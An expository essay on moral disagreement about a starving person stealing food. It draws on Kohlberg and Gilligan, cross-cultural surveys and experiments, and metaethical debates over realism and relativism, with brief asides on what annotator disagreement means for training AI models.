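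Kohlberg scored only the answer to "why". He placed people's reasoning at one of six stages and believed that people in every culture go through them in the same order. At the lowest stages, people think about punishment and their own interests. At the middle stages, they think about what others expect of them and what the law requires. At the highest, they think about rights and the principles that laws ought to serve. Either verdict can appear at any stage. One person might say Heinz should steal the drug because he will be happier with his wife alive, even if he goes to prison. Another might say he should steal it because a life matters more than property. Their reasoning is several stages apart. Someone who says he should not steal it, because the druggist has a right to fair payment, reasons at nearly the same level as the second person.

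The reasons behind people's verdicts matter because they determine what each person will say about the next case. Suppose the dying woman were a stranger to Heinz. Someone who defended the theft because a good husband looks after his wife would no longer have grounds for defending it, but someone who puts life above property still would. If both had labelled the original case "acceptable", a model trained on that label alone would have no basis for judging the new one.

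Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg, objected to how he ranked reasons. In her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, she compares two eleven-year-olds, whom she calls Jake and Amy. Jake says Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy says he should not steal it, but his wife should not die either. She suggests a loan, and worries that with Heinz in prison, nobody would look after his wife if she fell ill again. She thinks Heinz and the druggist should talk until they find a solution. Amy's answers scored about a stage lower than Jake's on Kohlberg's scale.

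Gilligan argues that Amy's reasoning is different, not less mature. Jake treats the case as a conflict between two rights and decides which is stronger, while Amy treats it as a breakdown in relations between people who ought to look after one another, and tries to repair it. Kohlberg developed his stages by studying boys, and Gilligan thought his scale therefore wrongly counted a concern for care and relationships as a failure to grasp principles. She associated that concern especially with women. Lawrence Walker's 1984 review of the research found that men and women seldom differed in their scores, which weakens that part of her case. But her main objection does not depend on a difference between the sexes, because a scale can undervalue a way of reasoning that both use.

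Carla objected that the hungry man could have asked for the loaf, which is similar to Amy's answer. Kohlberg's interviewers might have concluded that Carla didn't see the dilemma, but she could equally have been sensibly refusing to accept that the man's only options were to starve or steal.

### Asking the same person again

So far, we have treated each person's verdict as settled. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

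On average across the dilemmas, 49 per cent of the ratings changed. Many of these changes were small, but 14 per cent of the ratings switched from support for the act to opposition, or the reverse. The share of reversals ranged from 8 to 20 per cent depending on the dilemma. The average reversal covered about three and a half points, so these were mostly not people whose ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale.

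Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that philosophers welcome a change of verdict when someone has thought of a better argument or talked the matter over. But it is a problem when nothing relevant has changed, because two incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. A researcher who asks only once cannot tell whether an answer reflects a lasting conviction.

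In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. The researchers repeated six pairs among many others, changing the layout so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. For each repeated pair, they identified which patient a person chose more often and calculated how often the person chose that patient.

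When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals hardly ever changed their answers. In the larger study, with 82 participants, they stuck to their usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time, compared with 86 to 88 per cent on the three controversial pairs. Accidental choices do not explain the difference, because participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. People were less consistent and tended to take longer when they found a decision difficult.

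One of the controversial pairs divided participants almost as evenly as the starving case divides the British. Participants gave 53 per cent of their choices to a patient who would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, and 47 per cent to one who would gain twenty years, had no dependants and had waited three. If people had chosen at random each time, each person's more common choice would have made up about 59 per cent of their answers over twenty rounds. The actual average was 86 per cent, so most of the disagreement was between people who each had a fairly steady view.

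Their views still changed often enough to affect any data collected from them. If a person makes their usual choice 86 per cent of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ about 24 per cent of the time. This may not show in poll totals, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out.

None of these studies asked people twice about stealing food. If the food case resembles the controversial kidney choices, about one recorded verdict in seven would differ from the person's usual one. Even a model that always predicted Carla's usual verdict would then sometimes mispredict her recorded answer.

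## How cultures differ over theft and its excuses

The British are almost evenly divided over a starving person who shoplifts, but people elsewhere may not be. Respondents to the World Values Survey, which Pitesa and Thau used to compare richer and poorer people, rate acts including "stealing property" from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The table gives answers from interviews in 2017 and 2018, using World Values Survey (2023) data for Germany and Iraq and World Values Survey (2024) data for Turkey, the United States and Malaysia.

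| Country | Respondents | Chose 1, "never" (%) | Chose 2 to 5 (%) | Chose 6 to 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,528 | 90 | 10 | under 1 |
| Turkey | 2,415 | 82 | 12 | 6 |
| United States | 2,596 | 67 | 27 | 5 |
| Iraq | 1,200 | 52 | 36 | 11 |
| Malaysia | 1,313 | 45 | 34 | 20 |

These counts are not weighted to match each country's population, so small differences mean little, but the 45-point gap between Germany and Malaysia is substantial. Still, a large majority in every country chose the lower half of the scale, including about four in five Malaysians.

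Some of the differences may come from how people use a ten-point scale. Turks were 15 percentage points more likely than Americans to choose 1 ("never"), but almost equal shares of both groups chose 6 or above, so the gap comes from Americans who chose 2 to 5. An American who picks 2 and a Turk who picks 1 may both think that theft is wrong except in very rare cases, and differ only in how literally they take "never".

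The survey does not measure opinion on the food case, because the question leaves out the thief's need, the goods and the owner. Those details made a large difference to the answers in YouGov's British polls. Without them, one respondent may imagine a burglar and another a beggar, so they would be rating different acts.

Answers to the survey also depend on what people count as "stealing". If Anna agrees with Aquinas that a starving man who takes bread is not stealing, she can answer "never" and still approve of what he did. Someone who thinks he stole, but rightly, would choose a higher number. The survey would then record a disagreement even though both approve of what he did. Germans could therefore be the strictest of the five populations about "stealing property" without being the strictest about starving people who take food.

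### A bag taken on purpose or by mistake

Respondents have to imagine less when researchers tell everyone the same story and change one detail. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) did this with 322 people in ten societies on six continents, in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*. Eight were small traditional societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, who hunt and gather, the Himba of Namibia, who herd cattle, and the villagers of Yasawa in Fiji. The other two, which the researchers class as Western, were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. The study tested a common assumption in psychology, that people everywhere consider a person's reasons for acting when they judge an act. Almost all the evidence for this assumption came from industrialised countries.

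In the theft story, someone takes another person's bag. In one version he steals it, and in another he mistakes it for his own. Two more versions don't state his intention, only whether he had a motive. In one he has seen that the bag holds expensive things, and in the other that it holds nothing of value. Other stories describe hitting someone, poisoning a village well and eating a forbidden food. Each participant heard four stories and rated, on five-point scales, how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him.

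Intention and motive affected the ratings about equally, so the researchers combined them and compared "high intent" with "low intent". Across all the stories, high intent multiplied the odds of a rating one point harsher by about five. For theft, it multiplied them by 20. If the odds of a harsher rating were one to ten for a person who picked up the wrong bag, they would be two to one for a thief. High intent multiplied the odds by 7 for poisoning the well and by only 1.5 for forbidden food, and the effect for food could be due to chance.

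The societies also differed most over theft. The researchers' estimate of how much the effect of intent varied between societies was 1.54 for theft, 0.50 for poisoning, 0.45 for hitting and zero for forbidden food. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa judged a thief much more harshly than someone who took something by mistake. Among the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans, intent made little or no difference. Each society had an average of 32 participants, so the result for any single society rests on few answers, but the overall pattern is strong.

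Barrett and colleagues offer some conjectures about the cause of this pattern, though they did not design the study to explain it. In large societies, judges and other outsiders often have to settle disputes by explicit standards of evidence, which may have led to more elaborate rules about reasons and excuses. In some smaller societies, a whole family answers for what one member does, so that member's state of mind may matter less. The differences could also be accidents of history.

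The man with the loaf knew it was not his and meant to take it, so his theft is "high intent" in every society. Only his reason for stealing could count in his favour, and the only reason in the bag stories is that the contents are worth having. The results make it harder to assume that hunger counts in a thief's favour to the same degree everywhere, but they don't show where it counts more.

### Necessity without theft

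The same participants also judged stories in which someone hits another person and has a possible excuse. In one, a man hits someone to get at a bucket that he needs to put out a fire. Virtually every society treated necessity and self-defence as strong reasons for leniency. Average ratings were often neutral or close to it, and people in Storozhnitsa thought the man who needed the bucket deserved some praise. Even the Yasawans, who had not distinguished the thief from the person with the wrong bag, judged violence out of necessity or in self-defence more leniently than other violence.

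This is the best evidence that people in very different societies accept necessity as a defence. However, Barrett and colleagues tested it only for hitting someone, not for theft, and the emergency was a fire, which is easier to accept as an excuse than hunger. A fire can spread to other people's property, while a stolen loaf feeds only the man who takes it. Grotius thought that anyone who accepts an exception for fire should accept one for hunger, whereas Lord Denning accepted the first and refused the second. Participants in Los Angeles or Yasawa could have agreed with either of them.

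Other excuses worked in some places but not others. In one story, a man hits someone to stop a fight, unaware that the two fighters are only playing. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa judged him far more leniently than an ordinary attacker, while Yasawans did not. If the same holds for theft, societies would differ over a hungry man who takes bread because he wrongly believes that every charity in town has shut. No society was more lenient towards a man who hit a weak person because he sincerely believed, unlike his community, that toughening people up is praiseworthy. Similarly, a thief who takes bread because he rejects private property might get little sympathy anywhere.

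Ratings of badness, punishment and reputation rose and fell together across these stories. Ben thought the man was wrong to take the loaf but should not suffer for it, a view that would have produced a high rating for badness and a low one for punishment. That combination does not stand out in the averages, although some individuals may well have shared his view.

### Did everyone judge the same act?

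In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016) doubts that answers from such different places can be compared numerically. Words like "bad person" and "punishment" may not have close equivalents in every language, and people may have different ideas about what an interviewer wants. The Yasawans gave nearly the same mild rating to every act in the stories about intent, including the poisoning of a well. Sperber suspects they thought the proper way to do the task was to point to the middle of the row of answers.

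The Yasawans' leniency about necessity and self-defence is evidence against the idea that they pointed to the middle out of politeness, since they would probably have done so for those stories too. But they may still have understood the bag story differently from people in Los Angeles.

Sperber gives a reason to think they did. McNamara, Norenzayan and Henrich had observed in earlier fieldwork on Yasawa that villagers find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from people they know in the village. The resorts hire local people and soon dismiss many of them for stealing. The fieldworkers thought this might be connected with the villagers' custom of sharing goods according to need. The bag story is about strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another, so it may have described a kind of theft they take less seriously.

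This observation is closer to the food case than anything in the experiment. Where people routinely share according to need, a hungry man who takes bread from a rich shop may seem to be collecting what the shop should have given him. This is close to Aquinas's view that the rich owe the poor their surplus. The attitude to resorts resembles that of YouGov's respondents in Britain, who were more willing to accept shoplifting from a large company than from a small one.

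Clark Barrett, the lead researcher, conceded in the comments on Sperber's post that differences in interpretation might account for "some, much, or all" of the variation. He defended the study as a trade-off, because a team that covers ten societies cannot also study each in depth. An experienced ethnographer ran the work at each site and helped write and translate the stories. The team had deliberately avoided explaining the results, since an explanation made up afterwards would probably be wrong, yet people would still associate it with the data.

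Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked how the paper could claim that moral judgements vary when it had shown only that answers vary. Barrett pointed out that people who called an act very bad also wanted it punished and expected others to think badly of whoever did it. This is a good reason to believe that participants were making moral judgements, rather than using "bad" in a non-moral sense, but it does not show that they were all judging the same act. A developer who translates one set of stories and collects labels around the world has the same problem, because the labels will mix moral differences with differences in how people understood the stories.

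### Stealing for someone else

A thief may also have a duty to someone else, a situation that neither the survey nor the bag story covers. The psychologists Joan Miller and David Bersoff (1992) studied conflicts between such duties and justice with 140 children and adults in India and the United States. In one of their stories, a man must bring the rings to his best friend's wedding, but someone has stolen his money and train ticket, and nobody will lend him the fare. He can get there in time only by taking a ticket from the coat of a stranger, who has enough money to buy another. In conflicts of this kind, most Indians put the duty to the friend first, while most Americans put justice first, which in this story means not taking the ticket.

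Indians and Americans could take theft equally seriously and still give opposite verdicts on this case. *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, a later overview of this line of research, describes how Americans tend to treat helping people close to them as a personal choice, while Indians tend to treat it as a duty that comes with being a friend or relative. Someone who sees the trip to the wedding as a duty has to break either that duty or the rule against stealing, while someone who sees it as optional faces no such conflict.

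The man who took the loaf meant to eat it himself, so this difference may not affect how people judge him. It might if he were taking the bread home to his mother. Even then, people's judgements about a wedding are weak evidence of how they would judge a case of hunger. In an earlier study, Miller, Bersoff and Harwood (1990) found that Americans, like Indians, generally see a moral duty to help when someone's life is in danger, and that the two groups diverge when the need is smaller. If the mother were starving, Indians and Americans might therefore agree that her son had to help her but still disagree about whether stealing was permissible.

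Bersoff and Miller (1993) also compared excuses in the two countries and found that Indians were more willing than Americans to absolve people of responsibility for wrongs committed under emotional duress. Someone who excuses people on these grounds could reach Ben's verdict on a desperate man. A survey limited to whether the theft was acceptable would miss that verdict.

### Whose reasons count as mature

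In 1985 John Snarey reviewed studies of 27 cultural groups to test Kohlberg's claim that people everywhere go through the same stages of moral reasoning. The result that attracted most attention, according to Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011) in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning*, was that reasoning from principles, the highest level, was absent from all eight traditional tribal or village societies.

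Snarey attributed villagers' lower scores to bias in the scale, which Kohlberg had developed mainly with urban populations, rather than to less mature reasoning. Other studies support this conclusion. Some Indians appealed to the unity of human, animal and plant life, a moral principle that Kohlberg's theory does not discuss. Buddhist monks in Ladakh, in northern India, scored lower than laypeople. It seems unlikely that monks are worse at moral reasoning than their neighbours, and the researchers who tested them concluded that the theory could not deal adequately with cooperation and nonviolence. In Taiwan, people's scores could change depending on whether they reasoned as a father or as a son, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person is at one stage.

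Suppose a villager says that the hungry man may take the loaf because neighbours feed one another. An interviewer using Kohlberg's scale might treat this as only a report of what the village expects and give it a middling score, when the villager may mean it as a principle that would hold even if the village abandoned the custom. A developer who gave more weight to annotators with high scores would then discount some cultures' judgements because of where the scale was made. Snarey's criticism implies that a low score on this scale is weak evidence of a bad reason, though not that all reasons are equally good.

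Cultures may also differ in how much the law affects moral judgements. Sachdeva and colleagues describe Nisan's 1987 study of children in Israel. Secular Jewish children, from cities and from a kibbutz (a communal settlement), judged moral wrongs less severely when the law permitted them. Children from traditional Arab villages judged the acts wrong regardless. People who think like the first group might judge stealing food less severely after hearing that Italy's highest court had annulled Ostriakov's conviction, while people who think like the second might decide that the court was wrong.

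### Differences within a country and between countries

National averages don't show how much people in the same country disagree. In a rough calculation from the World Values Survey figures, counting each of the five countries equally, differences between the countries account for only about 12 per cent of the variance in ratings of "stealing property" (the average squared distance from the mean). Differences between people in the same country account for the other 88 per cent. Even with Germany and Malaysia alone, the two extremes, the share between countries is only about 21 per cent. These are five selected countries, so the worldwide share could be higher or lower.

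According to the same data, two randomly chosen Malaysians would disagree about whether stealing property is "never justifiable" about 50 per cent of the time. A German and a Malaysian would disagree barely more often, about 54 per cent of the time, while two Germans would disagree only 18 per cent of the time. A model that knew only a user's nationality could therefore guess a German's answer fairly safely, but its guess for a Malaysian would be little better than chance.

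Some of the variation within countries is probably noise. People often change their answers when researchers repeat a question, which increases the differences between individuals without affecting national averages much. Nationality may therefore explain more than 12 per cent of the variation in people's settled views. But it explains less if some of the gap between countries comes from national differences in how people use the scale.

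In Barrett and colleagues' stories about intent, overall harshness varied slightly more between societies than between people in the same society (estimated variances of 1.05 and 0.81). In their stories about excuses for hitting someone, it varied far less between societies than between individuals (0.37 and 1.60). A person's society was therefore a poor guide to how harshly they judged the stories about excuses, even though the ten societies range from hunter-gatherer groups to Los Angeles and so probably differ from each other more than most countries do.

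Divisions within a country can also be as wide as those between countries. The youngest and oldest Britons differed by 45 points on the starving shoplifter, the same gap as between Germany and Malaysia on stealing property, although the questions are too different for an exact comparison. Social class can also matter across borders. In a 1993 study, Haidt, Koller and Dias asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts that were offensive but harmed nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Sachdeva and colleagues report that richer and better-educated people in both countries did not regard these acts as moral wrongs, while people of lower status thought them as bad as acts that hurt someone. None of the acts was a theft, but the study shows that a Brazilian and an American of the same class can agree more closely than two Brazilians of different classes.

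Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, argues that researchers often miss disagreements within a culture because they treat it as a single pattern that its members absorb. On that approach, Americans have a morality of rights and Indians a morality of duties. Wainryb says that people everywhere care about both, and that they often disagree with their neighbours or resist local customs, especially when they have less power and benefit less from those customs. She cites a 2002 review of many studies, which found that differences between supposedly individualist and collectivist societies were neither large nor systematic. This does not refute Miller and Bersoff's result, but their result describes most Indians and most Americans, and a minority in each group disagreed with the majority.

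Her argument matters for developers who hope to avoid the problem by training a separate model for each country. A model that gave the most common Malaysian view of theft would still contradict a large share of Malaysians. They might also be the people with the most at stake, since a country's poor and its shopkeepers may not hold the most common view.

### Putting the food case to several cultures

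None of the studies described so far asked people in several cultures about a hungry person who takes food. The larger international comparisons of moral dilemmas have mostly been about killing. *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures* combines two datasets from 23 countries on dilemmas in which harming one person would save others. People were generally more willing to accept the harm if it didn't require physical force against the victim, but this preference was weaker in cultures with strict social norms. The paper recommends that researchers use more realistic dilemmas.

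People in many countries have answered a version of the food case in the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that the psychologist James Rest and colleagues developed from Kohlberg's theory. Its second edition, from 1999, describes a famine in a village in northern India. A father whose family is close to starving considers stealing food from the warehouse of a rich man who is hoarding it until the price rises. Respondents say what the father should do, then rate and rank the considerations that bear on the decision. Because the test scores only the ratings and rankings, comparisons between countries usually report how people reasoned but not how many would let him take the food.

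Even if published, those verdicts would cover only a case in which almost everything favours the thief. The father is stealing for his family, the owner has plenty and is profiting from the famine, and the village has little else to eat. Cultures that agree about him might still disagree about a man who takes a loaf from a small shop in a town with a food bank. To find out, researchers would have to vary the hunger, the owner and the available help separately in each country, and ask separately about wrongness and blame. On Sperber's approach, they would begin with fieldwork in each place, which could establish whether people there call it stealing when someone hungry takes bread.

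## What moral disagreement does and does not show

When about half the respondents to a survey accept a hungry person's theft and about half condemn it, their answers do not show what they disagree about. They may hold different moral standards, or they may share a standard but have different beliefs about how hungry the person was, what the shop lost and where else the person could have eaten. Carla blames the man who took the loaf because he could have gone to a charity. If Anna thinks every charity was shut, she and Carla may agree completely about when a hungry person may take food.

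Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, distinguish disputes about how to reach an agreed goal from disputes about the goals themselves. Evidence could in principle settle a dispute about how to reach a goal, but arguably not one about which goals to have.

### Different facts or different values

The psychologists Cecilia Wainryb and Elliot Turiel, among others, have argued that much of the moral disagreement between cultures comes from different beliefs about facts. Wainryb cites six studies, published between 1991 and 2004, in which people's moral judgements depended on their beliefs about the relevant facts. Two groups that both want to protect children, for example, can therefore disagree about whether smacking is wrong because only one of them believes it does any good.

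*Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that liberals and conservatives both judge acts by the harm they do, but make different assumptions about who is vulnerable to harm. When judging the same theft, one person might picture a frail man stealing from a rich supermarket, and another a healthy man stealing from a struggling shopkeeper.

A link between factual beliefs and verdicts does not show which came first. Someone who already condemns the man may find it easy to believe that the food bank was open, and some psychologists think that people often adopt factual beliefs to justify verdicts they reached by intuition. Researchers can test this by telling everyone the same facts and asking again. If the disagreement shrinks, different beliefs about the facts were causing part of it.

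The best-known evidence that some moral disagreements are not about facts comes from the philosopher Richard Brandt's 1954 study of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. Hopi children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and adults did not object. Brandt looked for a difference in factual beliefs that might explain why white Americans did object, such as a Hopi belief that birds felt no pain, but found none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he concluded that the two groups differed in some basic moral attitudes.

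The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams criticised this conclusion, arguing that an outsider can't easily establish that two groups understand an act the same way. Brandt's failure to find a difference in belief is also weaker evidence than a direct finding that both groups believed the same things. But even if he was right about the birds, factual beliefs could still explain much of the disagreement between cultures.

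### What Anna and Carla would have to agree on

Before their quarrel over the loaf counts as purely moral, Anna and Carla would have to share the same beliefs about at least these matters:

- how hungry the man was, and what would have happened if he had not eaten that day
- what food he could have got lawfully, and what he knew about it
- how he came to have no money
- what losing the loaf cost the shopkeeper
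- whether he meant to pay later, and would be able to
- whether excusing thefts like his leads other people to steal without need
- what people in the town understand by owning and sharing food.

The British respondents who split almost evenly over the starving shoplifter knew only about the hunger, so nobody can tell how much of their disagreement is moral. A survey that included all seven facts would give a better estimate, although some respondents might not believe them.

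Even the list involves moral judgement. Suppose both women accept that the man could have got a meal by begging in the street for an hour. Carla concludes that he had an alternative. Anna replies that nobody should have to beg for food, so begging does not count as one. They disagree about what a person may reasonably demand of him, though both might describe this as a disagreement about whether he "had a choice".

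### Mackie's argument

Suppose that Anna and Carla settle all the facts and still disagree. Some philosophers take disagreement of this sort as evidence against *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. The most influential argument is by the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, who set it out in 1977. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral codes differ between societies and periods, and moral beliefs differ between groups and classes within a society.
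2. Disagreement alone does not show that there is no truth to find, because scientists disagree too. But scientists disagree because they are speculating from inadequate evidence.
3. Moral disagreement has a different source. People's moral codes reflect their ways of life. They approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round.
4. This explains the variation better than the idea that people everywhere perceive objective values but mostly perceive them badly.
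5. The variation is therefore a reason to doubt that objective values exist.

Mackie's explanation fits the food case quite well. Villagers who share goods according to need may see little wrong with a hungry man taking bread from a rich stranger, while people who sell bread for a living may think it seriously wrong. Each group approves of the rules it lives by, and we can explain this without assuming that either has detected a moral fact.

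However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mackie's explanation of where moral codes come from is compatible with moral facts. People who live by the sea know about tides because of their way of life, and there are still facts about tides. If Mackie is right, the variety of moral codes doesn't support realism, but it doesn't show that realism is false either.

A stronger argument needs a premise that connects truth with agreement, such as the philosopher David Wiggins's premise that if a claim is true, people will come to agree on it under favourable circumstances. If Anna and Carla would keep disagreeing however favourable their circumstances, this premise implies that neither verdict is true. A realist could reply that moral truths exist but nobody can discover them. Few want to, because such a realism would have "about zero appeal", as the realist Russ Shafer-Landau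 puts it.

### Error, bias and vagueness

Most realists reply that hardly anyone judges moral questions under favourable conditions. Besides getting facts wrong, people may lack imagination or may never have compared one of their moral beliefs with another. The American philosopher David Brink especially stresses this lack of systematic reflection. Someone who would let a neighbour pull down a house to stop a fire, but would not let a starving man take a loaf, may never have asked what justifies the difference. If asked, they might find a good reason or change their mind.

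Self-interest can also distort people's judgement. A shopkeeper has a motive to condemn the theft, and someone who cannot afford food has a motive to permit it. Realists use this to explain why people disagree more about ethics than about subjects in which they have less at stake. Self-interest does not seem to explain much of the disagreement in Britain, where YouGov found that higher and lower social grades were equally likely to say that shoplifting is never acceptable.

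Other disputes may have no correct answer because the terms are vague. No particular hour marks when hunger becomes extreme need. A man who has gone two days without food might be a borderline case, while a man dying in a famine is not. A realist can accept this because, as Enoch explains in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, realism claims only that some moral truths are objective. The trouble with this reply is that well-informed people ought to notice when a case is borderline and become less sure of their answers, but the people in the fiercest moral disputes are quite sure of theirs.

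### Would the disagreement end?

Philosophers call a disagreement *radical* if it would persist even among people who knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without bias or mistakes. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias think they have found a plausible example in the work of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argued that white Southerners in the United States accept violent responses to insults more readily than white Northerners do. Nisbett and Cohen traced this "culture of honour" to settlers from herding societies, in which a man known to retaliate was less likely to lose his cattle to thieves.

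In one experiment, researchers sent employers across the country a letter from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version he had killed a man in a fight, after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Southern employers answered the first letter more sympathetically than Northern employers did, but the researchers found no regional difference in the answers to the second.

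Doris and Plakias tentatively argue that the difference over violence might survive under ideal conditions, because neither ignorance of the facts nor an obvious bias accounts for it. Nobody asked the employers to examine their views, so Brink could reply that a few hours of careful argument might have led them to agree. The experiment gives no sign of a similar division over theft from need, but stealing a car is very different from stealing bread, and employers' sympathy for an applicant does not show how they judge what he did.

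Professional philosophers have had more time to reflect than most people, and they still disagree about what makes an act right. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter treats this as especially strong evidence that some moral disagreement is radical. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought it too early to say, because people have pursued ethics independently of religion for only a short time. European scholars agreed on the right of necessity for about five centuries and then came to disagree, so its history gives little support to either view.

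A deeper difficulty is that there is no agreed list of distortions. Anna pities the hungry man. If pity clouds her judgement, an ideal judge would set it aside and might side with Carla. But if pity helps her grasp how bad his situation is, an ideal judge would feel it too, and Carla is the one missing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore considers it premature to estimate with confidence how much disagreement is radical.

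Mackie's argument may also prove too much. Philosophers disagree about free will, about numbers and about moral realism itself. If lasting disagreement showed that a subject contained no truths, there would be no truth about whether Mackie was right. His defenders have to explain why disagreement is stronger evidence against there being truths in ethics than in the rest of philosophy.

In 2008 the philosopher Sarah McGrath used disagreement to argue for a more modest conclusion, about knowledge. She holds that your belief is not knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. Anna's belief about the loaf could then be true without being knowledge, if Carla is as well informed and careful as she is. McGrath does not extend this to beliefs that only a few outliers reject, so her argument would not cast doubt on the claim that pain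 is bad.

### Can both of them be right?

Relativists account for lasting disagreement by denying that moral truth is the same for everyone. The philosopher Gilbert Harman compared morality to motion. Just as a passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat but moving relative to the track, he argued, an act is right or wrong only relative to a moral framework. He thought these frameworks come from unspoken agreements between people with unequal power. Everyone gains from a rule against harming others, but a strict duty to help the needy mainly benefits the poor, so the rich agree only to a weak one. This would explain why many people think it worse to steal a loaf than to refuse one to a hungry man.

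Harman also held that we can properly say someone ought not to have done something only if that person shares the agreement behind the judgement. If the hungry man has never accepted the town's rules of property, Carla can dislike what he did but cannot properly say he ought not to have done it. Ordinary judgement doesn't seem to work like this. Barrett and colleagues found no society in which people judged an offender less harshly because his moral beliefs differed.

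David Wong, another American philosopher, defends a more limited relativism. He thinks that moralities exist to help people cooperate and live worthwhile lives, and that human nature limits which moralities can do this. More than one morality is adequate on his view, but not all are. Anna's verdict could be true in a morality centred on the community, and Carla's in one centred on individual rights. A morality that left people to starve beside full warehouses might be inadequate.

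Relativism is harder to apply when the two people live in the same town. If Anna and Carla share standards, one of them has misapplied them. If each has her own standards, both can be right, but then it is unclear what they disagree about, since Anna's standards can permit an act that Carla's forbid. Some relativists answer that the disagreement lies in their attitudes, because one woman wants people to accept the theft and the other wants them to condemn it. Others hold that both are judging the same claim, but its truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it.

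Another of Harman's arguments relies on a theory of meaning according to which, within certain limits, the correct interpretation of what people think is the one that makes most of their beliefs true. If two societies call very different acts "wrong", this suggests that they mean different things by the word. Dogramaci (2021) criticises this argument and defends the common-sense view that moral truths do not vary from one society to another.

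Value pluralists can explain the disagreement while still holding that there is a correct answer. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends, helping others and not injuring them. None always outranks the rest, and Ross gave no formula for weighing them. He considered the duties self-evident, but thought that nobody could be certain what they require in a particular case. On his view, Anna and Carla may recognise the same duties but weigh them differently, in which case one of them is mistaken, though neither can prove which.

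Ross also thought that a duty keeps some force even when a stronger one overrides it. Someone who rightly breaks a promise to help a person in distress should try to make up for it later. By the same reasoning, the man should pay for the loaf when he can, even if he was right to take it. This is one way to explain the duty to repay, which has proved hard to justify.

Isaiah Berlin, a British historian of ideas, argued that basic human values can conflict when there is no common scale for comparing them. Some choices then involve a loss that careful thought could not have avoided. If mercy and the security of property conflict in this way, Anna and Carla may disagree without either having made a mistake. But Berlin still thought some choices were better than others. He held that a society's first duty is to prevent extreme suffering, so on his view Carla's verdict becomes harder to defend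 the closer the man is to starving.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American political philosopher John Rawls asked how people who disagree can live under the same laws. He argued that free institutions naturally lead to *reasonable pluralism*, in which people hold conflicting moral and religious views even though they reason carefully and in good faith. They disagree because the evidence is complicated, moral concepts have unclear boundaries, and people's experiences affect how they weigh things. If Anna once went hungry and Carla grew up above a shop, they may weigh need and ownership differently without either being unreasonable.

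This kind of *reasonable disagreement* does not imply that both women are right, and Rawls's theory does not settle which of them is. It concerns which law on theft the state could justify to both of them with reasons each could reasonably accept. Both might accept a law that lets shopkeepers recover their goods but spares starving people punishment, and still disagree about whether the man did wrong.

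### Do people think there is a right answer?

Some philosophers argue that ordinary people experience morality as objective, and that this is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think it is objective. Goodwin and Darley examined what people believe by asking 50 Princeton undergraduates to classify statements as true, false or an opinion. One statement, about theft, condemned robbing a bank to pay for a luxury holiday, and 61 per cent classified it as true. Only 2 per cent did so for a statement that abortion is permissible, and 8 per cent for one about assisted death, although on average participants agreed with both.

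The researchers then told each participant that someone else had disagreed with them about statements on which they had a strong view. Participants could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, or that perhaps neither of them was. The researchers combined both sets of answers into a score from 1 (least objective) to 3 (most objective). Moral statements scored 2.56 on average, compared with 2.91 for facts, 2.00 for social conventions and 1.34 for matters of taste. In a second experiment, 83 per cent of participants said that there can be a correct answer about the bank robbery, but only 22 per cent said so about abortion.

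Applying the robbery result to the food case would be risky. The robber wanted a holiday, and the researchers told participants to imagine normal circumstances, whereas the food case is about an exception. The food case may be closer to abortion in that people are divided over it. PsyPost's *Even young children can distinguish different kinds moral beliefs* describes a study by Heiphetz and Young (2016) in which preschoolers and adults thought that widely shared moral beliefs had only one right answer but controversial ones did not. People who know their country is split over stealing food might therefore doubt that there is a right answer.

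Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) observe in *Signaling (in)tolerance* that the number of people who agree with a moral claim has no obvious bearing on whether it is objectively true. They suggest that people may call a claim objective or relative partly to show how much they tolerate disagreement. In their experiments, participants saw relativists as more tolerant and objectivists as more serious about morality. But participants' answers did not change when they were told that someone who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate them, so the explanation remains unproven.

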